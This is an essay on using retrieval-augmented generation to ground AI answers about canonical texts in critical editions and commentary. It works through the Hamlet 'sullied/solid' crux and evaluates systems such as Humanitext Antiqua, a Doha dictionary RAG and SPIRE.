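# Grounding answers about canonical texts in critical editions and scholarly commentary through retrieval

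## Critical editions, commentaries and how retrieval works

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People ask these chatbots what *Hamlet*, the *Republic* or the Book of Job means. A model can answer from training alone, using what is called its parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first fetches passages from a collection, and the model then writes its answer with those passages in its input. Many systems also cite the passages. For canonical texts, the hope is that these answers will be closer to what specialists hold. Much depends on what the collection contains, and the most useful books to include are critical editions and scholarly commentaries, which few general readers open.

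### Editions, apparatus, commentaries and reference works

Old texts reach us in copies that disagree because scribes skipped lines, printers misread letters or authors revised their work. To make a critical edition, an editor compares the surviving copies, called witnesses, establishes a text and records the editorial choices in an apparatus. The apparatus is usually a band of abbreviated notes at the foot of the page or a list at the back, and it gives variant readings, the witnesses that carry them and editors' conjectures. In a commentary, a scholar explains the language, context and disputed meanings in notes keyed to passages. Reference works like dictionaries and concordances are organized by word or topic and supply evidence from outside the passage, such as what a word meant in 1600 or where else the author used it.

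An interpretive answer needs the edition for the wording, the apparatus for how secure that wording is, and the commentary for how scholars have interpreted it and why. An answer based only on the edited text can quote a passage accurately without revealing that scholars dispute its wording or meaning.

### One word in *Hamlet*

In the second scene of *Hamlet*, the prince, alone on stage, wishes his flesh would melt. Most people know the line as "O, that this too too solid flesh would melt", and many editions number it 1.2.129 (act, scene, line). David Bevington, in *Hamlet: The Texts*, his textual introduction for an online edition, calls it a "famous crux", meaning a place where the evidence leaves editors divided.

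Bevington describes three early texts of *Hamlet*. The First Quarto (Q1) of 1603 is an unauthorised book about half the length of the other two. The Second Quarto (Q2) of 1604 seems to derive mainly from Shakespeare's own papers. The text in the First Folio (F), the collected plays of 1623, probably goes back to a scribe's transcript. Hamlet's flesh is "sallied" in Q2 and "solid" in F. Q1 also has "sallied", but in a rather different line, which Shmoop's study guide *Hamlet by William Shakespeare* gives as "O that this too much grieu'd and sallied flesh". None of the three has "sullied", the word that many modern editors print.

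An apparatus compresses most of this into a few characters. The entry in the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Textual Notes* reads: "133. sullied] Q2 (sallied); solid F". (Bevington numbers the same line 129.) The Folger editors print the word before the square bracket, which they take from Q2, and they give Q2's spelling in parentheses. The reading they rejected, from F, follows the semicolon. Elsewhere, the editors write "Ed." beside words that an earlier editor introduced. They do not do so here, which implies that they regard "sullied" as Q2's own word in another spelling. Other scholars call it an emendation, a correction that an editor makes on judgement. The entry does not include Q1's reading or the reasons for the editors' choice.

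The choice of word changes what is troubling Hamlet. With "solid", he finds his body too substantial and wants it to turn to dew. "Sullied" would mean that he feels his mother's marriage to Claudius has dirtied his own flesh, according to Shakespeare Navigators' *Note to Hamlet, 1.2.129*. Taken at face value, "sallied" means attacked or assailed, according to *A Summary and Analysis of Hamlet's 'O that this too too solid flesh would melt' soliloquy* (Interesting Literature, 2019).

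The arguments for each word appear in commentary. *Hamlet's 'Sullied' or 'Solid' Flesh* (*Shakespeare Survey*, 1956) summarises J. Dover Wilson's case for "sullied". Wilson thought "sallied" was a misprint, with *a* for *u*, that Q2 copied from Q1. He thought the same misprint occurred in Q2's "slight sallies" at 2.1.39 and in "unsallied" for "unsullied" in *Love's Labour's Lost*. If he is right about the copying, the two quartos' agreement counts as only one witness. He also thought "solid" was absurd next to "melt" and "thaw", whereas Shakespeare elsewhere uses "sully" for dirt on something white, like snow. In Shakespeare Navigators' note, the same image supports "solid", because the flesh is to melt.

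Bevington prints "solid". He concedes that "sallied" could be a misprint for "sullied", which a scribe or compositor then "improved" into the Folio's word. But he believes that Shakespeare often revised his own plays, so he gives the Folio priority. In his earlier editing he had given more weight to Q2's closer descent from the author's manuscript, so his choice of word follows from a theory about the whole play. Editions therefore differ. Shakespeare Online's *Hamlet Soliloquy Glossary* reports "sullied" for the Arden Shakespeare, quoting Jenkins's edition on the "suggestion of contamination", and "solid" for the New Cambridge. Specialists have argued for both readings, so an answer that presents either as settled misinforms the person who asked.

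General sources sometimes mention the variants but can get the details wrong. Interesting Literature gives all three words, but in that passage it attributes "sallied" only to Q1 and explains the correction to "sullied" by that quarto's bad reputation, although the authorised Q2 also has "sallied". A teaching page from Internet Shakespeare Editions gives the same line for both quartos, when only the word "sallied" is the same in both. A reader needs the early texts, or an edition that reports them fully, to catch either mistake.

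### Why models lean towards the familiar reading

The popular reading of a passage is the interpretation that general sources repeat most often, and models are usually said to prefer it because of that frequency. Models are trained to predict text, so wording that appears on thousands of web pages shapes their predictions far more than wording confined to a handful of specialist articles. *Hamlet's 'Sullied' or 'Solid' Flesh* notes that "solid" is the traditional reading in *Hamlet*, and Shakespeare Online prints it in its free text of the play. Mowat and Werstine write in *Textual Introduction* that until the Folger released its own digital texts, anyone wanting Shakespeare free online had to rely mainly on the Moby Text, which reproduces a late-nineteenth-century version. An old text copied from site to site would weigh heavily in any collection that a company gathered from the web, even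 if every modern editor had abandoned it.

Some experimental evidence supports the general mechanism. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) finds that models' memorised knowledge correlates with the popularity of the things asked about, more strongly for some kinds of fact than for others. The researchers also tested ten models with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the passages significantly improved the smaller models' answers. Those models are now old, and the questions had short factual answers. It is reasonable to expect frequency to affect interpretations in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. Companies also train models further after pretraining, which can make them less likely to repeat whatever is most common on the web.

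An anecdote from the writer Henry Oliver fits the explanation. In a note to the Common Reader's *How good is AI at literary criticism?*, he describes a model generating the claim that Shakespeare's problem plays and his romances are often the same. Critics usually apply the first label to plays like *Measure for Measure* and the second to late works like *The Tempest*. Oliver had not heard the claim before and could find it only in "SparkNotes or similar", meaning study guides for students. He does not name the model or reproduce the exchange, and he was the only person who searched for the claim. The version in the study guides may even be a simplification of some scholar's argument.

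Oliver argued more broadly in the essay that models were improving. He tried them on an old exam question about Chaucer's *Clerk's Tale*. ChatGPT's answer in 2023 consisted of generalities about characterisation and themes, while the answer from o1, an OpenAI model since superseded, began with Petrarch and included the detail that the husband announces his test of Griselda in advance. A reader who replied to the essay found that models handled the pentangle in *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight* but failed on the Green Chapel, about which critics have written much less. This is a second anecdote, and it concerns thin coverage more than popular error, but frequency would account for both.

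### The basic retrieval pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their models were tiny by today's standards, but basic systems still follow the same steps.

They began with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into separate pieces of 100 words, which gave 21 million of them. Such a piece is a chunk, the unit that the system stores and fetches. A program called an encoder then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and a higher sum means a closer match. In the notation of the paper, with *x* for the question and *z*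 for a chunk, the weight of a chunk is

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x))

where d(z) and q(x) are the two embeddings. The exponential widens the gaps: three chunks that score 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Closeness here is something the encoders learn. In this case they had learned it from two sets of factual questions, by practising on passages that contained the answers.

The system keeps only the *k* best chunks, and Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training. Their language model read the question joined to each chunk in turn, and the system combined the results. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* is

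p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), summed over the top *k* chunks.

An answer scores well if the highly ranked chunks make it likely, and chunks outside the top *k* contribute nothing. Many later systems skip the weighted sum. They paste the top *k* chunks into a single prompt, number them, and instruct the model to put the right number after each sentence. The model can still attach a number to a sentence it didn't draw from that chunk, because the instruction is only text in the prompt and nothing in the computation enforces it.

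### Running the *Hamlet* question through it

Suppose a student asks what Hamlet means by "too too solid flesh" at 1.2.129, and the system's builders chose good editions.

A retrieval system's builders can lose the apparatus before any search begins, when they gather the files. Bevington's modern-spelling text, *Hamlet (Modern, Editor's Version)*, prints "solid" with no variant beside it, because he discusses the crux in the separate introduction. The Folger Shakespeare Library likewise puts its reading text on one page and its textual notes on another. If the builders collect only the play, they get an editor's decisions without the evidence for them.

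When notes and text share a page, converting it to plain text can lose or jumble the notes. *Act 3* in the online New Cambridge edition by Hirschfeld and Edwards (2019) offers textual variants and explanatory notes through markers in the lines. In plain text the markers remain but the notes are lost, as in "And\*\* can you by no drift of circumstance\*". Text extracted from the PDF chapters of a Cambridge edition keeps the notes but jumbles them. In *Act 3 Scene 1* the line number 55 fuses with the first word of a speech by Polonius. In *Act 3, Scene 2* the variants for the end of one scene run into those for the next, and "I would have" becomes "Iwouldhave". Files in TEI, the standard markup for scholarly texts, can tie each variant to its word if the builders preserve the markup.

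Splitting a text into chunks can separate a note from the information needed to interpret it. In Folger's list of notes, the heading "1.2." is well over a hundred words above the entry for "sullied", and the key that explains "Q2" and "F" is even higher, so a 100-word chunk containing the entry can't include either. The system then stores "133. sullied] Q2 (sallied); solid F" among about twenty similar fragments with no act or scene, although the same list has other entries numbered 133 in 1.1 and 2.2. Attaching the play, act and scene to every chunk would show which line the entry refers to. Commentary can also be far from the line it explains. The Arden Shakespeare edition that prints the three early texts in two volumes summarizes their differences in a headnote to each scene, but Hamlet speaks the "sullied" line more than a hundred lines into the scene.

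Then the system ranks the chunks. The student's question shares a whole phrase with every study guide and reading text that prints "solid", but only one word with the apparatus entry. The embedding of a string of abbreviations probably lies far from that of a question about meaning, though for *Hamlet* this is a guess. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) tested similarity ranking on another collection, 102,189 articles from the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, by comparing the similarity scores of chunks with their relevance to historical questions. The rank correlation was 0.275, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A language model judged relevance, so the figure does not show how historians would have ranked the articles. The paper's broader criticism is that standard RAG looks for the single best passage to answer a factual question. A crux has no such passage, because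 the evidence lies in the disagreement between several.

The line number doesn't help the search much because editions number lines differently. The same line is 129 in Bevington and 133 in Folger, and Shakespeare Online lists "solid" under 132. Folger's notes have no entry for 1.2.129, but they do have one for 1.3.129, where the early texts differ between "From" and "For".

Only the *k* highest-ranked chunks go into the prompt. If *k* is five, five pages that quote and paraphrase "solid" can take every place, which leaves out a commentary note ranked sixth. Basic ranking scores each chunk separately and doesn't penalize repetition, so a reading that many pages copy from one another takes up more of the places.

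Even when the right entry reaches the model, the model has to decode it, and the familiar line is already in its parametric knowledge. That knowledge can strongly affect the answer. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. When the system wrote about Hemingway, the retrieved documents stopped mattering once it had produced the first word or so of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and the model could finish the title correctly from memory. After "too too", the model could likewise produce "solid" from memory despite the apparatus entry. The answer might then cite Bevington's text, which does print "solid", and pass a check of citation support, which tests whether a cited passage supports the sentence attached to it, without telling the student that "sallied" exists.

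There are four main views of what retrieval can do about this. Advocates of a closed corpus would let the system search only a preselected collection of editions and scholarship. Others, including Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, would redesign retrieval around how scholars find and judge their sources. Supporters of open web search value searching far more material than any fixed collection holds, though the system may keep returning the popular reading. Sceptics argue that no set of sources, however well chosen, can settle what a text means.

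## The case for a closed scholarly corpus

In the *Hamlet* example, pages that repeat "solid" could take every place in the prompt. A closed corpus keeps such pages out. If the builders admit only texts that scholars have edited, a study guide can't outrank a commentary, however many websites copy it. The system can cite each passage by its standard scholarly reference, so a reader can look up every claim in a printed edition. Users can also find out what a fixed collection contains and what it lacks, which nobody can do for the web.

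Some advocates go further, holding that the collection matters more than the model. In *人文学研究の「高度化」と「民主化」に向けたAI活用モデル*, slides for a committee of Japan's education ministry, Naoya Iwata (岩田直也, 2025) argues that humanities scholars should compete on the quality of the material they supply to language models, rather than on building the models, where computing power determines who succeeds. He thinks that with good enough specialist data, even a general-purpose model can produce the best answers in the world.

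### How Humanitext Antiqua works

Iwata, a classicist at Nagoya University, leads Humanitext Antiqua, a system for asking questions about Greek and Latin literature. He built it with Ikko Tanaka and Jun Ogawa. In *Humanitext Project*, Ayatsuka explains the motive using the example of asking what the ancients thought happened to the soul after death. ChatGPT answers at once, but it draws on sources of uneven quality that are hard to use in research. A scholarly database has reliable sources, but a search for "soul" can return tens of thousands of results, too many to check.

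The collection has grown quickly. *Invitation to Try Humanitext Antiqua* (Ancient World Online, 2024) lists 22 authors and about 400 texts in October 2024. Two months later, *Major Update to Humanitext Antiqua* (Iwata, 2024) announced 94 authors and 942 works, and by late 2025 the team was working towards 2,500 works. According to Humanitext, the texts come from the Perseus Digital Library, from First1KGreek (part of the Open Greek and Latin project) and from editions that contributors supply through the project's Planetarium initiative. A tab in the app lists the edition behind every work, so users can check which edition they are quoting.

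A user can first narrow the search by genre, author, work or any combination of these. Someone interested in justice might search only Plato, or only the tragedies of Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides.

Embedding models represent Greek and Latin poorly, and a short passage cut from a dialogue often doesn't name the speaker or the subject. Humanitext (2025) therefore uses a language model to write an English gist of each passage before anyone asks a question, filling in the missing subject and background, and makes its embeddings from the gists. The paper calls this "context-oriented translation" and describes English as the "pivot language" that embedding models represent best. When a question arrives, the system compares it with the gists but fetches the original Greek or Latin.

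At the end of Book 9 of Plato's *Republic* (592b), Socrates says that the city he and his companions have been describing may exist only as a pattern in heaven. A short excerpt from this passage could refer to the city only as "it". For example, a gist of the excerpt might read, "Socrates tells Glaucon that the ideal city may exist only as a heavenly model, and that a person can become its citizen." A question about whether Plato thought his city could exist would then match the gist.

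The gist also commits the system to an interpretation. Some translators of this passage have the person who contemplates the pattern "found a city within himself", while others have him make himself a citizen of the heavenly one. The first rendering makes the city more plainly an image of the soul, so a question about the soul is less likely to retrieve the passage if the gist has only "citizen". The answer may quote Plato's Greek faithfully and still depend on a choice a language model made months earlier, which the user never sees.

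Iwata, Tanaka and Ogawa (2024), in *Improving Semantic Search Accuracy of Classical Texts through Context-Oriented Translation*, tested the method on Plato's works. Experts reviewed the results, and the team reports that the gists improved search accuracy without relying on published translations. The team has since added hybrid search, which combines embeddings with a kind of keyword matching. Embeddings can find a passage that shares no words with the question, while keyword matching is better at catching a rare name or technical term.

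Finally, the language model writes an answer and attaches references such as "Plato Republic, 588b". Here "588b" is a Stephanus number, which gives the page and section in the edition of Plato that Henri Estienne (Stephanus in Latin) published in 1578. Modern editions and translations print these numbers in the margin, so a reference leads to the same passage in any of them, unlike a line number in *Hamlet*, which can vary between editions. A reader who doesn't know Greek can open a translation at 588b and find Socrates returning to the claim that injustice benefits a person who has a reputation for justice.

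Users can choose how the system answers. Study Mode translates its quotations and explains technical terms, and Research Mode quotes the Greek or Latin and may discuss grammar. In Conversation Mode the model plays the chosen author and replies in the first person. No Context Mode answers from the model's general knowledge instead of the corpus, so users can opt out of the closed corpus.

Humanitext says retrieval ensures that answers rest strictly on evidence from the corpus. This overstates what retrieval alone can do, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

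### Measuring the search

Developers often test RAG systems with toolkits like RAGAS, which use a language model to score, among other things, whether the retrieved passages are relevant and whether the answer follows from them. Iwata told a workshop in February 2026 that such metrics don't necessarily suit the humanities, as reported in Humanitext's *Naoya Iwata and Ikko Tanaka Presented at the UTokyo Digital Humanities Workshop* (2026). One reason is that questions there rarely have a single correct answer. He also pointed out that the sources come in layers, with original works, commentaries, and fragments.

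The books of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus are lost, and much of what survives of them is quoted by later writers, including Plutarch, who quotes Chrysippus to attack him. A search for Chrysippus on fate might therefore return a page of Plutarch. That page would rightly score high for relevance, but a historian would want to know which words are Chrysippus's and which are Plutarch's.

Iwata's team ran a pilot evaluation with experts and proposed three measures: source stratification, source type sensitivity and result diversity. The workshop report gives neither formulas for the measures nor scores. Judging by their names and Iwata's argument, stratification would test whether the results keep the layers apart, and source type sensitivity would test whether the search finds the kind of source the question calls for. Result diversity would lower the score of a search that returns near-copies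 of one passage, which basic ranking allows. Humanitext's *About* lists the project's publications up to March 2026 and includes the pilot only as a talk. The measures are a reasonable proposal, but outsiders can't test them against Humanitext's own results until the team publishes scores.

Even a collection of reputable sources can be one-sided, so diversity matters too. *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research* (2026) warns that retrieval may repeat the biases of historical archives. The researchers collected documents about Napoleon in English, French and Dutch to test how the range of sources affects the range of perspectives in the answers. A closed corpus of only French sources could give well-cited answers about Napoleon that leave out how the Dutch saw him.

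### A historical dictionary as the corpus

The clearest numbers for a closed corpus come from work on Arabic. *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (Eltanbouly and Rashwani, 2026) describes a system built to explain words in the Qur'an and in hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Models trained mostly on modern web text can give an old word its present-day meaning. The Doha Historical Dictionary of Arabic records how words have changed over more than ten centuries, and each entry includes a dated quotation with its author and source.

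The system treats each of the dictionary's 198,346 entries as a separate document. A small classifier first identifies what sort of information the user wants, such as a meaning, a date or an etymology. The system then searches the entries, and a second model, the reranker, compares the question with each candidate and reorders the list. The language model receives only the parts of the entries that suit the question. For a question about a date, it receives the word, the quotation and the date, but not the grammatical details.

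Arabic diacritics show short vowels and other features of pronunciation. Users often leave them out, so the builders removed them from the copy that the system searches. They kept them in the copy that the language model reads, because two different Arabic words can have the same letters.

Keyword search alone found 58.6% of the relevant entries in its top ten results here, slightly more than the 53.1% found by the best embedding model. Eltanbouly and Rashwani find this unsurprising because people who consult a dictionary usually type the word they want to look up. Combining both methods and adding a reranker trained for the task raised the figure to 65.2% and usually put a relevant entry first.

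They then asked three models 1,000 questions about meaning, with and without the dictionary. Fanar and ALLaM were built for Arabic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much larger Google model, since superseded. The table gives average correctness scores for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Without the dictionary | With the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar | 54% | 89% |
| ALLaM | 56.85% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% |

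With the dictionary, Fanar scored about as well as Gemini did without it. This is good evidence for Iwata's view that a specialist collection can make up for a weaker model. It also suggests that strong models gain less from such a collection, and today's models may give more of these meanings correctly without help.

The test favours retrieval, however. Eltanbouly and Rashwani generated the questions and correct answers by filling templates with the dictionary's own entries, so a system scores well by repeating the dictionary. If commentators disagree about a word in a verse, a model answering from memory could lose marks for giving a defensible meaning that differs from the dictionary's. They acknowledge that generated questions may not reflect the variety of questions people ask.

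Gemini also marked the answers, including its own. A human evaluator checked 200 of them and gave the same score in 83% of cases, and the average difference between their scores was close to zero. That makes the marking credible, but the results still benefit from taking both questions and answers from the dictionary. Many of the remaining errors came from words that differ only in their diacritics. On a wider set of questions, Fanar scored lowest, at 72.2%, on identifying parts of speech, where a single vowel can change the answer.

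### Using the structure of an edition

A dictionary can be divided by entry, but a long text has to be cut at more arbitrary points. Cutting the Folger notes to *Hamlet* every hundred words separated the entry for "sullied" from its act and scene. In his slides, Iwata identifies the same weakness in TEI files. He describes their tree structure as ideal for storing and displaying texts but bad for cutting them up, because the information that explains a passage sits higher in the tree.

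Castellon, Chiffoleau and Miasnikova, in *Faire du neuf avec du balisé* (2026), show that the tree can also help. They worked with the Valentin Haüy Association, a French organisation founded by and for blind people, whose library holds more than a million pages of ordinary print. They tested on periodicals for soldiers blinded in war, which they had encoded in TEI with simple markup for sections, headings and paragraphs.

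The program first samples the files to work out what kind of document they contain and which divisions make sensible chunks. If those divisions average more than 400 tokens (the word fragments that models read), it splits the text by paragraph instead, and it splits any paragraph over that limit into sentences. It then copies information such as the author, date, section title and type of division to every chunk. A chunk from a 1927 bulletin keeps its date and section title wherever it ends up, and users can filter the results by date. The "sullied" entry also needed this kind of information attached to it.

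The collection contained 284 files, split into 27,609 chunks. Castellon and colleagues asked the system a handful of questions and found the answers clear and faithful to the documents. When they repeated a question, they got much the same answer from the same sources. When the collection had no answer, the system reported that it had found none, which is valuable in a closed corpus because the model might otherwise give a plausible guess from memory, as often happens. Two further collections, of First World War letters and of documents about the Holocaust, gave similar results.

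Castellon and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They report no scores and no comparison with ordinary fixed-length chunks, so their experiment can't show how much the markup improved the answers. The periodicals also have no textual variants, and their markup was much simpler than that of a critical edition. Humanitext is attempting the harder task of handling critical editions, with a program that reads the TEI files from Perseus and links critical notes and apparatus to the main text. If it works well, a search that finds a disputed line would also return its variants.

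### One school's teaching

An older project used a closed corpus that does contain commentary, but all of it from one source. In *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, Mandikal (2024) built VedantaNY-10M to answer questions about Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy that interprets the Upanishads and the *Bhagavad Gita*. The corpus consists of 765 hours of YouTube lectures by one monk, Swami Sarvapriyananda of the Vedanta Society of New York, which a speech recognition program transcribed into about ten million tokens of text. It contains no edition of the Upanishads or the *Gita*.

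Mandikal found that embeddings could miss Sanskrit terms, so she combined them with keywords. The score of a passage *D* for a question *q* with keywords *κ* was

S(D,q) = λ · Sim(z_d(D), z_d(q)) + (1 − λ) · Sim(z_s(D), z_s(κ))

where z_d stands for the embedding, z_s for a list of numbers that records which words occur, and Sim for how closely two lists match. She set λ to 0.2, which gave the keywords four-fifths of the weight. A passage that matches the question's general meaning at 0.9 but its keywords at only 0.1 scores 0.26. One that matches at 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.58 and ranks well above it.

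Computational linguists and experts in the tradition compared answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, with and without retrieval by embeddings. They preferred the answers with retrieval 81% of the time, and the keyword method improved on embeddings in a separate comparison using another model. But a model without retrieval had little chance on some of the questions, which were about stories the monk had told in his lectures. Mandikal had chosen the lectures because she wanted material the model hadn't seen in training. The system also sometimes retrieved irrelevant passages, which could cause new errors.

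The answers could only cover what the lectures covered. In the *Chandogya Upanishad*, a father tells his son *tat tvam asi*, "you are that". Advaita takes this to mean that the self and Brahman, the ultimate reality, are identical. Madhva, the medieval founder of a rival school, divided the syllables differently and read "you are not that". A system that searches only an Advaita teacher's lectures will give his school's interpretation, perhaps mentioning opposing views as he describes them. That suits a student of Advaita, but someone who asks what the Upanishad means would get accurate citations for only one side of an old dispute.

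### Who supplies the interpretation?

Most of Humanitext's corpus has the opposite problem, because it holds original works and little modern commentary. Suppose a user asks whether Plato meant his ideal city as a political programme. The search might return 592b, where the city may exist only in heaven, and 473d, where Socrates says that cities will have no rest from evils until philosophers rule. These passages support different answers, and scholars have argued at length about how to weigh them. Plato's works can't contain that debate, so the model has to supply it from parametric knowledge, where the popular reading is likely to be strongest. Every citation could be correct while the interpretation came from the kind of source the corpus was meant to exclude.

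An advocate can answer that the user at least has both passages and can judge between them. That is a real gain over an answer with no references, especially for questions that the text itself settles, such as who says what and where. But a user who hasn't met the debate won't know that anything is missing, and checking the citations won't reveal it. Humanitext recommends No Context Mode for seeing how an interpretation fits into a larger context, so on this kind of question the user leaves the vetted collection just when specialist guidance would help most.

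The objection applies less to the Doha system, because the definitions in a historical dictionary are scholarly conclusions drawn from evidence. The natural remedy for Humanitext is to add commentaries. Its team has worked on linking Aristotle's texts to ancient commentaries and on a data model for attaching annotations to classical texts. Ancient commentaries would give the model real interpretations to cite, but the commentators had commitments of their own. Simplicius, who wrote in the sixth century, wanted to show that Aristotle and Plato largely agreed, and few modern specialists would accept his account without argument. Modern commentaries are harder to add because many are still in copyright.

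In his slides, Iwata proposes a more ambitious remedy, a knowledge graph, or network of linked facts. People, concepts and scholarly theories would be the points, and each link would record whether one text quotes, criticises, mocks or agrees with another. Commentaries and earlier research would supply the evidence for the links. A system could then trace a dispute about a passage from one scholar to the next. Tanaka has cautioned that even stating that one text refers to another relies on a long tradition of interpretation, so building the graph would itself be scholarly work. Iwata accepts that only specialists can do it and warns that Japan is running short of them because far fewer students now go on to doctorates in these fields.

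The team has also presented a system that generates commentary on classical texts. If a language model writes those notes and they are then added to the corpus, readers will need to know which notes a scholar wrote, because they can't tell from a citation alone.

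## The case for redesigning retrieval around scholarly method

If Humanitext added every modern commentary on Plato to its collection, a user who asked whether the ideal city was a political programme would still get only the few passages that best matched the question. Those passages might all come from scholars who agree with one another, because a similarity search has no step for finding opposing views. Engineers designed standard RAG to find the best passage for a factual question. Some builders conclude that good sources are not enough and want to redesign it around how scholars gather and weigh evidence.

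Jing (2026), in *Traceable Scholarship*, points out that a chunk is not a unit of argument, because an argument in intellectual history may run for several pages. Jing also separates claims by the evidence they need. One well-matched passage, cited by page in a named edition, can settle the claim that Kant divides humankind into several races in a certain text. The claim that this classification is in tension with Kant's universal history needs passages from several works, the reasoning that connects them and the counter-examples.

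A system can at least try to tell such questions apart. In *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), a router labels each question about the *Storia di Milano*, a history of Milan, as specific or general, and counts questions of interpretation as general. At Stanford, the historian Giovanna Ceserani is leading an attempt to design a whole AI framework from historians' research practices, according to the university's *Historian leads project to design new AI architecture for humanities research*.

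These builders disagree about who should choose the evidence. SPIRE, released in May 2026, leaves the choice to software agents, while HistoRAG, released that June, leaves it to the historian.

### Seven agents and a shared pool

*Extending AI for Research to the Humanities* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIRE, a system that takes a research question and writes an essay citing passages from classical Chinese and Latin texts. Its design is based on the work of John Unsworth, who proposed in 2000 that humanities researchers have a few basic operations in common, which he called scholarly primitives. SPIRE uses seven primitives and has an agent for each, which is a language model with its own instructions and a single task.

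The agents share one list of passages, the EvidencePool. Each entry holds a passage with its standard reference, its language, the kind of search that found it and several scores. If the question compares two authors, the entry also records which side the passage belongs to.

Pan and colleagues trace a question comparing Cicero's *De Re Publica* with the *Analects* of Confucius through a series of agents. The Discovering agent identifies the works and languages, breaks the question into sub-questions and searches for a pool of passages. Annotating reorders the passages by their importance to the interpretation. Comparing aligns the Chinese passages with the Latin ones. Referring checks where each passage comes from and flags any work that the question names but the corpus lacks. Sampling then reduces the pool using quotas for each work, side of the comparison and sub-question, so that passages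 from Cicero don't displace those from Confucius. Illustrating ties claims to citations, and Representing writes the prose. A further step reviews the draft and, if it is inadequate, starts another round of searching, at most twice. The finished comparison drew on 14 passages.

The searches run over three tiers. The local tier is close to ordinary RAG, a similarity search over chunks of 1,000 tokens. To build the other two, a language model extracted the people, works and concepts from all 86,843 chunks, along with the relations that the texts state. The community tier groups items that the texts link closely. The cluster tier groups items with similar descriptions, even if no text connects them. A model summarises each group, and when a question matches a summary, the system retrieves the passages behind it. The community tier corresponds to Quentin Skinner's way of studying the history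 of ideas, which explained texts by the debates their authors took part in. The cluster tier corresponds to the rival approach of Arthur Lovejoy, who followed ideas across centuries and traditions.

To rank a passage *u*, the system gives it four values:

score(u) = (t, s_w, s_a, s_cos)

Here t is the tier, s_w records a match with a work the question is tied to, s_a a match with another anchor such as an author, and s_cos the embedding similarity. The system sorts passages by t and uses each later value only to break ties. Local passages come first, then community, then cluster. If a question about *De Re Publica* brings in two local passages, one from that work with a similarity of 0.55 and one from Seneca with 0.80, the passage from *De Re Publica* ranks higher because s_w is compared before s_cos. Pan and colleagues call this rule provenance-first and compare it to the weight that humanists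 give documentary evidence over surface resemblance.

For the *Hamlet* question, the rule would stop study guides from gaining an advantage by repeating the student's phrase. It could also rank commentary lower, because a note about *Hamlet* is not a passage from the play. Builders who wanted commentary near the top would have to label each note with the work it explains.

### A test on 406 published papers

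Pan and colleagues needed a way to score essays that have no single right answer. Two graduate students read 406 peer-reviewed papers and recorded by hand each paper's research question, its findings and the primary passages it cites, about 29 per paper on average. SPIRE received only each paper's title and research question. For a paper on Cicero and divination, for instance, the test measured how many of the passages cited in the paper SPIRE found.

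Pan and colleagues compared SPIRE with three other systems that used the same language model. One answered from memory, and the others were plain RAG and GraphRAG, which searches a network of linked concepts and summaries of its parts. SPIRE's pool contained 44.3% of the cited evidence, compared with 22.4% for plain RAG, the best of the others. The matching was fairly generous, since a passage counted if it came from the right work and also matched the citation in wording, chapter or embedding similarity. When the team looked for the exact sentences among the top ten results, SPIRE found 5.6% and the model answering from memory found 3.6%. These figures are low partly because ten results will rarely cover 29 citations, but with twenty results SPIRE still found only 7.8%.

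The size of SPIRE's lead is less certain than the headline figure of 44.3% suggests. That figure counts everything in the pool, which favours a system that searches many times. Within the top ten, SPIRE leads by 24.0% to 14.5%. An appendix gives 53.7% for SPIRE and 35.2% for plain RAG at the same matching thresholds as the headline result, and Pan and colleagues don't explain why the figures differ. SPIRE was ahead at every threshold they tried.

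On questions comparing Chinese and Latin texts, SPIRE recovered 36.5% of the evidence, and no other system recovered more than 13.8%. Pan and colleagues explain that a plain similarity search tends to favour one tradition and miss evidence from the other. The same could happen with a question about two schools of commentary on the same text.

### Why plain RAG scored below no retrieval

Two scholars, one in classics and one in philosophy, scored the answers to 100 of the questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They read the four answers to each question in random order, without the systems' names, and never saw the published paper's answer.

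| System | Accuracy (expert A) | Accuracy (expert B) | Evidence quality (expert A) | Evidence quality (expert B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.62 | 4.25 | 2.26 | 1.47 |
| Plain RAG | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| GraphRAG | 2.30 | 2.66 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| SPIRE | 4.46 | 4.94 | 3.99 | 4.76 |

Taken at face value, the results show that plain retrieval did serious harm. That would weaken the case for a closed corpus, because plain RAG here searched only classical texts.

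Much of the gap probably comes from how the baselines behaved. Pan and colleagues ran them in their standard published configurations, without tuning. Plain RAG often gave terse quotations or refused to answer. Asked whether Confucius should count as a Chinese Cicero, it retrieved unrelated passages from Quintilian and Seneca and responded that they were insufficient. When it failed to find relevant passages, its answers shrank to around 270 characters, and the experts compared these with full essays.

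A refusal is sometimes the right answer. Jing wants systems to print an explicit "no evidence" marker instead of answering from memory, and Castellon and her colleagues counted their system's reports of empty searches as a strength. A rubric that rewards accuracy, depth and coverage will score a fluent essay from memory above a refusal, even when the reader can't check the essay. Here, though, the refusal reflected a real failure, because the search should have found something about Confucius.

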